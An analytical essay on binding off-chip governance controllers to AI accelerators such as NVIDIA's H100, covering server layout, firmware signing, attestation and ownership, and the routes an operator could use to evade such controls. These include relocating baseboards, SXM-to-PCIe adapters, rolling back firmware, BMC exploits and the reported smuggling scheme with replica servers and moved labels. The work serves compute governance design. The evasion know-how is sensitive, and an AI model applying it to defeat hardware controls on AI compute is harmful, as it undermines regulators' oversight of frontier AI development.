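# Binding off-chip enforcement to the AI accelerators it governs

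## The parts around an accelerator and what binding them would require

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA, the dominant designer, calls its accelerators graphics processing units, or GPUs. The most advanced AI models need thousands of these chips at once, and only a few companies can make the chips, so AI governance researchers have looked for ways to apply rules through the hardware. They have proposed devices that report how much computation a developer has used, and devices that stop an accelerator whose licence has expired.

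A device intended to monitor or limit an AI accelerator can be built into the accelerator's own chip. Off-chip enforcement instead puts the device in the server's management computer, a network card or a switch, and "controller" here means any such off-chip device. Engineers can deploy a controller sooner than they can redesign a chip, but it provides no control if the accelerator keeps computing after someone unplugs the controller. Binding stops the accelerator from doing useful work without its authorised, working controller. Whether binding holds depends first on how the server's parts fit together.

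### Inside an eight-GPU server

The DGX H100 is a complete NVIDIA server with eight H100 GPUs. Each GPU's circuits occupy a die, a single piece of silicon. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die in the same package and hold the model and its intermediate results. The package sits on a module, a removable board that carries one accelerator, and eight modules plug into a larger baseboard. NVIDIA sells the baseboard with its modules installed as the HGX H100. The baseboard also carries four NVSwitch chips, each connected to all eight GPUs, so the GPUs can exchange data without the data leaving the board.

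The baseboard fills one tray of the server. A second tray holds the motherboard with two Intel processors, which run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Eight network interface cards (NICs) sit between the trays and carry traffic to and from other servers. NVIDIA's published port table matches each card to one GPU. Cables connect the NICs to external switches, and the cables and switches form the fabric that joins many servers into one cluster. According to NVIDIA, the newer DGX B300 has much the same layout, with eight GPUs and eight cluster NICs, but it has two NVLink switches where the H100 server has four.

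Two small computers manage this hardware. The baseboard management controller (BMC) monitors and manages the whole server independently of its main processors and has its own network port. The hardware management controller (HMC) does similar work for the GPU baseboard alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for the British research agency ARIA, treats BMC and HMC as two names for one component. The distinction matters for binding because a part on the GPU baseboard and a part on the motherboard need not depend on each other. Larger installations have more management computers. NVIDIA puts separate BMCs in the switch trays of its rack-scale systems and in its BlueField data processing units (DPUs), which are NICs with their own general-purpose processors.

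### What each part can observe and stop

The data path consists of the memory, links and chips that carry the workload. Petrie and Aarne give rough speeds for an H100: 3 terabytes a second to its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink to other GPUs, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the general-purpose connection to the rest of the server and the network. The sideband is separate, low-speed wiring that carries management traffic such as temperature readings, power settings and firmware updates. Even the BMC's outward network port runs at only 1 gigabit a second, about a thousandth of the PCIe figure. A controller that has only the sideband cannot inspect the computation and has to infer what it can from side effects such as power draw.

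The BMC can monitor and control much of the server, but its commands don't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, which documents the management interface of the DGX B300, lists temperature, power and cooling readings, GPU tray sensors, and an inventory of components with their firmware versions. An administrator can use the same interface to cap power or force the whole machine off. Outside software can also set a power limit for individual GPUs, as NVIDIA's *Redfish API* explains, but a lower limit slows forbidden and permitted runs alike.

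More detailed information about the GPUs usually comes from sources other than the baseboard management controller (BMC). Lenovo's *management options* lists the BMC separately from nvidia-smi in a table of management interfaces for a rack-scale server. nvidia-smi is the NVIDIA program that monitors and manages GPUs "in-band", meaning through the server's own operating system. Its readings therefore pass through software that the operator administers.

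The HMC is closer to the GPUs. NVIDIA disables several remote restart and shutdown commands for it "for security reasons", which makes it harder to interrupt with remote commands. This does not establish whether the GPUs would stop if the HMC failed.

A NIC sits on the data path between its GPU and other servers, so it can block or encrypt the traffic between them. An external switch has a similar position for many servers. Neither handles the traffic that the eight GPUs in a server send one another through the NVSwitch chips, so a limit in a NIC or an external switch can restrict the size of a cluster but cannot prevent a job that fits inside one server.

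### Firmware, keys and attestation

All these parts run firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. Whoever chooses a controller's firmware decides what the controller enforces, and manufacturers use pairs of cryptographic keys to restrict which firmware it accepts. The manufacturer keeps a private key and signs each firmware release with it. The device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Under secure boot, the device checks the signature as it starts and runs only code that the manufacturer signed.

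An old release with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so some devices add rollback protection, which compares the release's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects anything older. The DGX B300's update service normally installs only newer firmware, but NVIDIA says an administrator can override that rule with a setting. The rule alone is therefore not rollback protection, and one should look for the hardware check itself.

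The root of trust is the component whose keys and first code the other checks depend on. It may be a separate chip. NVIDIA, for example, lists one external root of trust for the B300's BMC and another for the firmware that starts its main processors. Physical access weakens even a well-designed check. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's supply voltage during signature verification so that unsigned firmware passes. These attacks work on devices that lack protection against such faults. Designers commonly respond by repeating the important steps and comparing the results.

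Secure boot controls what a device runs, and attestation gives another party, the verifier, evidence of what that is. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, which prevents the device from replaying an old answer. The device measures its firmware by computing a short fingerprint of the code, then signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key. The verifier checks the signature with the device's public key, relying on a certificate in which the manufacturer states that the key belongs to that device. It then compares the fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of approved firmware.

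The H100 already has much of this equipment. Drawing on a report from the research organisation RAND, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes secure boot, keys that NVIDIA fuses into the GPU at manufacture, and attestation reports that a protected area of the server's main processor verifies. NVIDIA built these features for cloud customers who share hardware, and the RAND report warns that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. They also let an H100 prove its own state to a processor, whereas binding requires the accelerator, or something it cannot work without, to check the controller.

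### Why anyone would put enforcement off the die

Enforcement is more secure on the die than off it, as Petrie and Aarne accept. A monitor inside the chip has direct access to the computation, and an attacker has more trouble altering signals that never leave the silicon. The case for off-chip enforcement is mainly that it could be deployed sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a redesigned accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace its predecessors in frontier AI development. A retrofit could be added to accelerators already in service, with less help from the company that designed them.

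*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs, including the H100, lack tamper-evident monitoring of their use. The H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

A separate controller can also be small and simple, and its designers can publish the design for rival governments to examine without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets. Some off-die measurements, such as supply current, do not need the operator's cooperation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used supply current to detect undeclared training.

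Ansari's survey of the field weakly supports the interest in off-die methods. It sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement onto a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. The currently deployable enforcement mechanisms are administrative, because they rely on cloud companies refusing customers, governments restricting exports, and regulators requiring developers to report. Hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences all require research and development. Ansari rates limits on networking as speculative when they are in the chip and near-term when external infrastructure imposes them. But Ansari gives no design for the external limits and does not explain what would keep an operator from moving the accelerators to a network without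 them. The near-term rating therefore covers only how soon someone could build the limiter, not how soon someone could bind it to the accelerators.

### Retrofitting a controller

Petrie and Aarne give the fullest list of candidates for an off-die controller. The main components of their proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), are a "guarantee processor" that observes the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects against physical tampering. For existing accelerators, they consider either adding the processor as a new part or reusing a part already there.

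| Retrofit option | What it could observe | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Added sensor | Outside measurements such as power draw | No direct view of the workload's data |
| Card in a spare PCIe slot | Possibly the accelerator's memory | An attacker could falsify reads on their way through other components, and NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked such access as of 2025 |
| Reused or replaced NIC | Traffic with accelerators in other servers, and possibly memory | Large cloud companies would have to replace network hardware and protocols of their own |
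| Reused BMC or plug-in control module | Board information such as power use, and possibly memory | Off the main data path, so false readings may be easier to supply |

The plug-in control module in the last row is a datacenter secure control module (DC-SCM), a standard board that carries a server's management and security functions. An operator can exchange it without replacing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne see this as an advantage because a flexHEG version could replace the standard one with little effect on the accelerator's performance. They like the NIC partly because it can also be replaced, and note that Amazon already substitutes its own NICs in NVIDIA's rack-scale systems. Their other reason is that a NIC can serve as an "interlock", a component through which data must pass.

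An evader benefits from the same convenience, because a socket that accepts a regulator's module will also accept an ordinary one unless something else in the machine prevents it. Petrie and Aarne concede that retrofitted hardware "may be easier for an attacker to decouple from the accelerator" than integrated hardware, and they rely on the enclosure as a defence. They warn separately that the control module could remain in place, run approved firmware and still receive false data.

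### The binding problem in five questions

Offline licensing is a concrete example of the problem. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a licence that a chip uses up as it works, after which the chip slows down or turns off. A control module in the server could instead hold the licence and cut the GPUs' power limit when it expires. Judging that binding requires asking five questions about what the operator can do and still have an accelerator that does useful work.

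1. Can the operator remove the controller? The answer depends on what the GPUs need from it. NVIDIA's documentation settles only the reverse dependence: when fewer than three of the DGX H100's six power supplies work, the server cannot boot, yet the BMC remains available. The BMC can therefore run without the GPUs. Binding needs GPUs that cannot run without the BMC.

2. Can the operator rewrite it? The module stays in its socket, but new firmware omits the licence check. Secure boot prevents this only if the operator cannot obtain a valid signature, and so the holder of the signing key matters as much as the check.

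3. Can the operator silence it? The module and its firmware are intact, but its commands never reach the GPUs, or its reports never reach the regulator. A fail-closed system stops when an expected message does not arrive. A fail-open system carries on, and a broken connection then has the same effect as permission.

4. Can the operator deceive it? An honest controller with false readings will reach the wrong conclusion by the correct procedure. If the module meters the licence by power draw, for example, an understated reading makes the licence last longer.

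5. Can the operator replace it? The substitute might be an ordinary module, or a genuine controller that belongs to another machine. Attestation can expose the ordinary module. It does not by itself show that a genuine controller is attached to the accelerator in question.

A single "yes" is enough to defeat the binding, and fixing one weakness may leave the others untouched. Signed firmware, for example, does not help if the part has been removed from its socket. Where rival states monitor each other's chips, the binding must also satisfy those states as well as its designer. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the perceived chance of subversion may be enough to undermine the arrangement. States might then insist on full visibility into every workload, or power down their chips under foreign inspection and lose the income from running them.

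The resistance a binding needs depends on who is trying to break it. A covert adversary breaks the rules only where it expects to escape detection, so evidence of tampering can deter it if someone inspects the machines. An overt adversary no longer minds detection and only needs the accelerators to keep working. Petrie and Aarne conclude that commitments about future use must also survive an overt attempt to disable the controller.

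In both cases the adversary may own the server, and CNAS notes that commercial hardware protections do not typically anticipate a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call for defences against skilled attackers up to and possibly including states. Ansari is less demanding, arguing that even a state would find it uneconomic to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, so governance hardware need only make cheating expensive for lesser actors and detectable for states. This argument is persuasive for circuits inside a die, where an attack takes a specialised laboratory. It is much less so for a controller on a plug-in board, because an operator who can replace one board during maintenance can probably replace a thousand.

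## Finding out what the accelerator needs from its board

An operator can escape a controller without attacking it, by moving the accelerators to a machine that has none. They will still work there if the new machine can supply what they needed from the old one. Designing or judging a binding therefore starts with auditing the accelerator's dependencies.

An accelerator mostly needs eight things from its surroundings. These include electrical power, cooling, a clock (the regular pulse that keeps its circuits in step), and a reset signal that starts the circuits from a known state. It also needs a link to a host computer that sends it work, and a driver, the software through which the host's operating system uses it. It runs firmware, and for large jobs it exchanges data with other accelerators over the fabric.

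The auditor then asks who else could supply each item. A dependency is generic if a board designed from published specifications can meet it. It is costly if a substitute exists but requires a lot of money or labour, or substantially reduces performance. It is secret if the supplier must hold a cryptographic key that the operator cannot get. A generic dependency does not bind the accelerator to the controller. A costly one may deter an operator with a few accelerators, but an operator with thousands can spread the engineering cost over all of them. Only a secret dependency can stop a well-funded operator, and then only if the controller itself holds the key.

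An undocumented signal does not count as secret, because an engineer with a working server can observe and copy it. The auditor should also record when the accelerator needs each item. If it needs the controller only at start-up, an operator can remove the controller afterwards and keep the machine running until the next restart.

### What NVIDIA's baseboard takes from the server

For the H100 generation, an auditor can do much of this work from documents, because NVIDIA has published the interface. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes the baseboard with its eight GPU modules as a unit that other companies can build into their own trays and chassis. Norton and Ober wrote it for the Open Compute Project, an industry body for sharing hardware designs, and one stated aim was to let other accelerator makers use the same enclosures.

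The power supply must have enough capacity, but it does not have to identify itself to the baseboard. The baseboard takes direct current at a nominal 54 volts and draws up to 6,860 watts, or about 127 amperes. Norton and Ober allow the power cables to come from "any power source", including a 54-volt supply connected directly. A supply this large is heavy equipment, but a firm that fits out data centres can buy one.

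Eight PCIe connections, one for each GPU, carry work from the host's processors, and a narrower one serves the NVLink fabric. The server also supplies the reference clock and the reset. By default, a single reset signal covers every device on the board, and a single clock arrives in two identical copies. A board would not need a key to produce either signal. Norton and Ober leave cooling to the chassis designer and give an inlet temperature range of 5 to 40 °C for the baseboard.

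Management traffic runs on its own wiring, which consists of two I2C buses (I2C is a simple, low-speed standard for connecting chips), a USB link for the HMC, a slow PCIe link for a programmable chip on the baseboard, and some individual signal wires. This would be the most natural place for a check on the server's controller, but the specification doesn't include one, nor does it require the tray to identify itself before the GPUs start. Its section on hardware management has only two sentences, which name the types of wiring and refer designers to a pin map.

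Despite that omission, the firmware might still require a signed answer. The document is an early version that leaves some matters to a separate design guide, and firmware on the baseboard could require the answer over the USB link without any change to the connectors. But many companies build their own servers around this baseboard, and NVIDIA would have to give each of them a way to produce the answer.

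The paper audit is discouraging for a controller on the motherboard, such as the BMC. Another suitable tray could provide every documented supply that crosses the edge of the baseboard. An operator who moves the whole baseboard, which weighs about 32 kilograms, takes the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips and the HMC and leaves the BMC behind.

Accelerators from other makers often follow an open standard for the module, the OCP accelerator module (OAM). The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.5* (2022) sets out the module's connector pinout, power profile and cooling. Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* describes different products built to the standard as interoperable. Large buyers want to be able to exchange parts, and a secret dependency would limit their ability to do so.

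A controller gains little by merely degrading the host link. A PCIe link consists of parallel lanes, and according to Supermicro's *PCIe Interface*, the HL-325L, an OAM accelerator card, falls back from 16 lanes to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 if it cannot establish the wider connection. The narrower link would slow data delivery, but a job that works mostly from the accelerator's own memory could continue.

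### Taking single parts off the baseboard

A controller in the HMC is better placed than one in the BMC, because it moves with the baseboard. To evade it, the operator has to separate the HMC from the GPUs, and server makers already document that work as a repair. Norton and Ober list 32 GPU screws, four for each module, with the note "Required for RMA" (return merchandise authorisation, the procedure for sending back a faulty part). NVIDIA therefore expected technicians to remove individual GPUs from the board.

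Lenovo's *The H100/H200 GPU Model components*, part of a service manual, lists the HMC card, the GPU baseboard and the single GPU with its heat sink as separate replaceable parts. Lenovo reserves all three jobs for trained technicians. According to Lenovo's *Remove the HMC card*, two screws hold the card to the baseboard, but the technician must first take out the processor and power assemblies above it. Lenovo's *Install the HMC card* calls for two people and a lifting device that can support 181 kilograms. Dell (2024) has a video on replacing the same card in its PowerEdge XE9680, so Lenovo's servers are not the only ones with a removable HMC card. Lenovo's *SXM5 GPU Model components* covers a different Lenovo server, in which technicians can separately replace a GPU, the board that carries the GPUs, the power distribution board and the PCIe switch board.

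The GPUs may depend on the HMC even though it can be replaced. The manuals leave open whether the GPUs start with the HMC socket empty, whether they keep computing if the card fails during a job, and whether a new card needs some approval from NVIDIA before the GPUs accept it. The answers determine whether a controller in the HMC could bind enforcement to the GPUs, and an auditor would have to get them from NVIDIA or from tests on a real server. If the GPUs do require a particular HMC, the designer must also provide a way for an honest technician to fit a new one.

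### Accelerators at work outside their servers

Accelerators that run on other boards give more direct evidence than manuals do. Lenovo Press notes that NVIDIA sells the H100 both as a PCIe card, which fits a standard expansion slot, and as an SXM module, the type that the HGX baseboard carries. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU* describes the same choice for the A100, the previous generation. The cards work in servers with no HGX baseboard, so the basic chip design does not require that baseboard. But a card has its own circuit board and may run different firmware, so an SXM module could still require something from the baseboard that the card does not need.

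The PCIe cards also offer some evidence on whether the accelerator needs the fabric. NVIDIA usually presents the H100 NVL, a later PCIe card with 94 gigabytes of memory, as a pair joined by an NVLink bridge. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, installed a single card for *Can You Run the 94GB NVIDIA H100 NVL PCIe* and found that NVIDIA's management software recognised it normally. The article gives no benchmark, but a reader commented that a single card ran without trouble and that an older, slower version of PCIe was enough for AI work.

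Not every board can run an accelerator. On NVIDIA's developer forum, krystianostrowski043, in *Problem with A100 80GB*, described an A100 card that did not even warm up in a desktop computer. The reply was that NVIDIA intends such cards for certified servers and does not officially support using them on consumer motherboards. This lack of support would not stop an operator who can buy a suitable server motherboard.

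The best-documented case of a module, as opposed to a card, concerns the V100, released in 2017, two generations before the H100. The module has no ordinary PCIe connector, so Oscar Molnar used an adapter to put one in his gaming computer, and he reported the cost in *I Put a Datacenter GPU in My Gaming PC for £200*. According to *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop*, the module stayed below 50 °C under load with a fan and ran a 27-billion-parameter language model at 32 tokens a second, sharing the work with the computer's existing RTX 4080. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* covers a similar project, in which a YouTuber paid about $100 for a V100 module and another $100 for the conversion, then ran AI benchmarks on it.

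For this older module, power, clock, reset, host link and cooling were all generic, and an amateur could afford them. The evidence for the H100 is much thinner. In 2024 an adapter for H100 modules appeared on a Chinese second-hand marketplace at 114 yuan, about $16. Zuhair, in *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs*, noted that nobody had tested it yet. He estimated that its connectors could deliver 525 watts, whereas Norton and Ober allow for up to 700 watts per GPU, so even a working adapter might reduce performance. Connatser, in *You can install Nvidia's fastest AI GPU into a PCIe slot*, could not tell how many such adapters existed or whether anyone used them. The listing is a reason to test an H100 module on a foreign board, but it does not show that one works there.

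One hint that a module may not work on a board it wasn't designed for comes from an anonymous Hacker News commenter, who wrote that AMD MI250X accelerators removed from HPE servers need "some proprietary HPE magic to work", and that nobody seemed to have worked out what it was. The comment is unverified, and the obstacle could be anything from an unusual start-up sequence to a cryptographic check. An auditor would want to know which, because a start-up sequence protects the accelerator only until someone publishes it.

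### Firmware and drivers already in the operator's hands

Of the items on the list, firmware is the one for which the manufacturer most clearly holds a secret. Secure boot stops an operator from writing replacement firmware for the H100, but moving the accelerator doesn't require any. Anyone who owns a working H100 already has correctly signed firmware for it, and the signature remains valid on a different board. Signing protects the firmware from alteration but doesn't tie the accelerator to its board. To bind the two, a design needs a secret that the controller must use repeatedly, for instance at every start-up.

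Drivers have the same weakness. Newer NVIDIA drivers no longer support the V100's generation, so Molnar used older versions that did. When a manufacturer withdraws support, existing copies of the driver still work, but they stop receiving improvements and security fixes, which over time may become a problem for an operator who needs current software.

### Repair without the manufacturer

An operator cut off from the manufacturer also loses official repairs. In BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, an NVIDIA spokesperson called running banned chips without the company's backing "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The same report describes a repair trade that has developed without NVIDIA's support.

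About a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced NVIDIA GPUs by July 2025, according to two of them, which said they mostly worked on H100s. The United States had banned sales of the H100 to China in 2022, before its launch. One company said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800). It advertised a test room with space for 256 servers, where it reproduced customers' data centres. The other said it could repair 200 a month, for about a tenth of the GPU's original price. Their services included finding and repairing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts.

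The report makes it hard to believe that board-level work on an H100 requires NVIDIA's help, though it does not establish that the companies ran GPUs without an HMC or moved them to unapproved boards. The repair volumes may also be overstated, because the owners spoke anonymously and had an interest in sounding busy. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so an operator would pay these fees only occasionally. Dependence on the manufacturer for repairs is at most an expense, and a designer should assume that an evader can hire people skilled enough to diagnose an H100's circuit board.

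### Stand-in servers and moved labels

All of this assumes the inspector is looking at a real accelerator. Inspectors have often relied on a server's appearance and serial number, and anyone can supply those. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted GPUs to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on.

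The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to pass an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. The manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there, according to the indictment as reported in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a broker named Willy Sun and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*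 (2026).

Labels failed in other cases too. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports a charge that a New York man hired workers to replace NVIDIA's labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that, in a separate case, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty to smuggling after his H100 and H200 GPUs were shipped under descriptions such as "adapter modules".

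An inspector who switched on each unit and challenged its GPUs would have exposed the replicas, because an empty shell cannot pass attestation even with a genuine sticker. The Supermicro case does not otherwise show that an operator can separate accelerators from their controllers, since the smugglers allegedly shipped complete servers. A licence module inside those servers would have gone to China with the GPUs, and its value would then have depended on whether the new owners could remove it and keep using the GPUs.

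### What a rack-scale accelerator would lose

A detached accelerator loses more if it came from a rack-scale system. An operator who moves a whole HGX baseboard keeps all eight GPUs and the fast links between them, while one who takes a single module loses its links to the other seven. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs through switches in separate trays of one liquid-cooled rack. A compute tray taken from that rack holds only four GPUs and loses the switches, the rack's power distribution and its coolant supply. The GPUs also share circuit boards with their host processors, so removing a single GPU would be much harder than undoing four screws.

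These losses make the switch trays a more promising place for a controller than anything outside an HGX baseboard. But they are only losses of performance and convenience, and an operator with the right facilities can provide coolant and power. A job that fits on four GPUs gains little from the other 68. The firmware or driver might refuse to start a tray without its switches, but ServeTheHome's test of a single H100 NVL card was on a different product, so a designer who wants to rely on such a refusal needs to test for it. The operator can also move the entire rack, including the switches.

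The table marks each dependency for an H100 module or baseboard and for a rack-scale GPU. The rack-scale marks are inferences from how NVIDIA builds the system, not test results.

| Dependency | HGX (H100) | Rack-scale | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Generic | Costly | A suitable 54-volt source can feed an HGX baseboard; a tray from a rack needs a substitute for the rack's power distribution |
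| Clock and reset | Generic | Generic | Ordinary signals that need no key |
| Host link | Generic | Costly | PCIe is a common standard, but a rack-scale GPU shares a board with its host processor |
| Cooling | Generic | Costly | The chassis designer chooses the cooling for HGX; the rack supplies liquid |
| Driver | Generic | Generic | Existing copies keep working, though support for older chips ends |
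| Firmware | Secret | Secret | Only the manufacturer can sign it, but the operator already has a signed copy |
| Fabric | Costly | Costly | A single HGX module loses seven fast neighbours; a rack-scale tray loses 68 |
| BMC on the motherboard | Generic | Untested | The published HGX interface asks for no proof of the BMC's identity |
| HMC or its equivalent | Costly, perhaps secret | Untested | Technicians can replace the HMC, but the manuals leave open whether GPUs run without it |
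| Repair and spare parts | Costly | Costly | Independent companies in China say they repair H100s for a fee |

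## Deciding who controls the management controller's firmware

An operator who cannot take the BMC out of the server may still be able to install firmware that omits the licence check, depending on whose signature the BMC accepts. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) defines the firmware owner as whoever controls which firmware may run on a device. That owner need not have bought the device, or even possess it, so a regulator could own the firmware of a BMC in a cloud company's server. The firmware owner is usually the manufacturer.

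### How a BMC starts

The AST2600, a chip that ASPEED makes for BMCs, is a good example because developers worked out its secure boot in public. Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, set out a design for OpenBMC, an open-source version of Linux for management controllers, and a team at IBM implemented it for the Power10 server. The BMC starts in four steps:

1. The chip runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. The Open Compute Project requires an immutable first stage of this kind in its rules for secure boot.
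2. The ROM code copies a small loader into the chip's internal memory and checks its signature against public keys in one-time programmable memory, which consists of fuses or similar cells that can change only once.
3. The loader contains another public key, which it uses to check the main bootloader.
4. The main bootloader checks the Linux kernel and its start-up files, then starts them.

Each stage checks the next before starting it, so an operator who alters the kernel must get the altered version signed. Engel's chain stops at the kernel and its start-up files. A licence-checking program stored elsewhere would need a further check, or an operator could replace it without changing anything the chain covers.

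One-time memory is small, so a chip can save space by storing only a hash, or short fingerprint, of the public key. The full key arrives with the firmware, and the ROM code accepts it only if its hash matches. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into their own chips, works this way. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that develops Caliptra, names Google, Microsoft and AMD as committed users in the July 2025 revision of its specification. The group's published fuse list includes a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's keys and separate bits for revoking individual keys.

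CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* gives each firmware release a security version and stores the lowest acceptable version in fuses. A device may run version 10 while its fuses still allow version 7, so its operator can go back if the new release causes problems. A regulator who learns of a flaw in the licence check must therefore raise the minimum as well as publish a fix. Raising the minimum permanently burns more fuses, and only ROM code may do this, before any changeable firmware runs. Another fuse, meant for development devices, turns off the version check.

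An auditor also has to confirm that secure boot is on. Jeffery (2021), in *meta-ibm*, enabled signing of the first loader for an IBM BMC and noted that the chip also boots signed firmware with secure boot disabled. OpenBMC's general build settings leave that signing off by default. A signature on the firmware file is therefore weak evidence that secure boot is on, so the auditor needs to read the device's fuse settings.

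A development key left enabled in a sold product is another risk. Engel's design allows a key pair that developers share openly, which the manufacturer must disable before selling the product. OpenTitan, an open design for a separate root-of-trust chip, limits the damage if the manufacturer fails to do so. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* specifies a type for each key, which determines the life-cycle stages in which the key works. A test key does not work on a device in production use.

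### Three ways to assign the keys

The simplest arrangement fixes the manufacturer's keys in the chip at the factory. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* includes a fixed-owner mode for such products. Only the key holder can authorise new firmware, though Palmer and colleagues note that firmware owners commonly delegate this by signing other parties' keys. The operator cannot replace the governing firmware without defeating a check, and neither can a regulator unless the manufacturer cooperates. Rival states might also worry that the manufacturer's home government could order it to release firmware that served that government's interests.

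Owner enrolment lets the operator install its own keys. Engel's design offers this as an option. It stores the public key for the main bootloader in a small separate memory chip, which accepts a new key only while a jumper on the board is set. The first loader must still be signed with the manufacturer's key. The jumper stops remote attackers from replacing the bootloader key, but the operator has the board and can set the jumper. With this option enabled, the operator can lawfully write and run BMC firmware that has no licence check.

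Caliptra requires both the manufacturer and the owner to sign the root of trust's firmware. A chip whose fuses hold a hash of the owner's key will not boot firmware without that owner's signature. The operator, as owner, can therefore block a manufacturer's release, but it cannot run its own firmware unless the manufacturer also signs it.

Transferable ownership lets control pass from one party to another during the device's life. In OpenTitan, the current owner signs a command that unlocks the chip. The new owner creates keys, and either the current owner or the chip's maker endorses them. The chip verifies the endorsement, installs the keys and tries to start the new owner's code. It disables the old keys and locks itself again only after that code starts successfully.

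The manufacturer cannot unlock a chip that an owner has locked. A newer OpenTitan draft describes ownership transfers "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer", which helps an operator but makes things harder for a regulator who relies on the manufacturer. The chip's current owner can lawfully replace the owner's part of the firmware. But the manufacturer still signs the first stage that can be changed, and according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, every OpenTitan device shares the manufacturer's stages. A designer could put a licence check in those stages so that the owner cannot change it.

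Two NVIDIA engineers, Hillier and Zhang, wrote an ownership-transfer specification for the Open Compute Project with three modes. A volatile key disappears when the device loses power. A locked key stays until someone proves control of a separate unlocking key. A device in the disabled mode accepts no owner's key and relies on the manufacturer's. The first party to install a key becomes the owner without the manufacturer's approval, so a regulator who wanted to be the owner would have to install its key before the server reached its operator. The manufacturer can remove a locked key during a repair, unless the device lets the owner disable that ability. Where the manufacturer must also sign the firmware, the owner can again only veto it.

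Transferring ownership of a device can weaken its rollback protection. Hillier and Zhang want the minimum version to return to the manufacturer's baseline when a device changes owners, so that each owner can set its own policy. Under CHIPS Alliance's rollback specification, a new owner inherits the existing minimum, even though CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes Caliptra's transfer feature as following the Open Compute Project's design. OpenTitan's draft lets an owner reset the minimum for the first stage of its own code. Inheritance is safer for binding because otherwise an operator could transfer a BMC to a subsidiary and reinstall a properly signed old release with a known vulnerability in its licence check.

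### Flaws in real BMC firmware

These arrangements work only if the BMC carries out its checks correctly. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how NVIDIA's security researchers examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. Without the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. Some flaws exposed usernames and passwords, and others let a logged-in user read and alter the memory of a running program. A memory error in the login code let the researchers run their own code without logging in. The firmware lacked several standard defences, such as a randomised memory layout, that would have made exploitation harder. From the BMC, the researchers also gained control of the server's main operating system.

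On 11 March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware that let a remote attacker bypass authentication. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum. AMI released patches the same day the flaw was disclosed, but server makers then had to build the fix into their own firmware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that installing it required downtime. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers already exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 16 July as the deadline for action.

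The AMI login flaw matters less to binding than its severity score suggests, because it gives outsiders administrator access that the operator of a governed server already has. A regulator should worry more about flaws that let an administrator install firmware the manufacturer never signed. The Hacker News (2025) described two such flaws in Supermicro's BMCs as medium severity, with scores of only 6.6 and 6.4.

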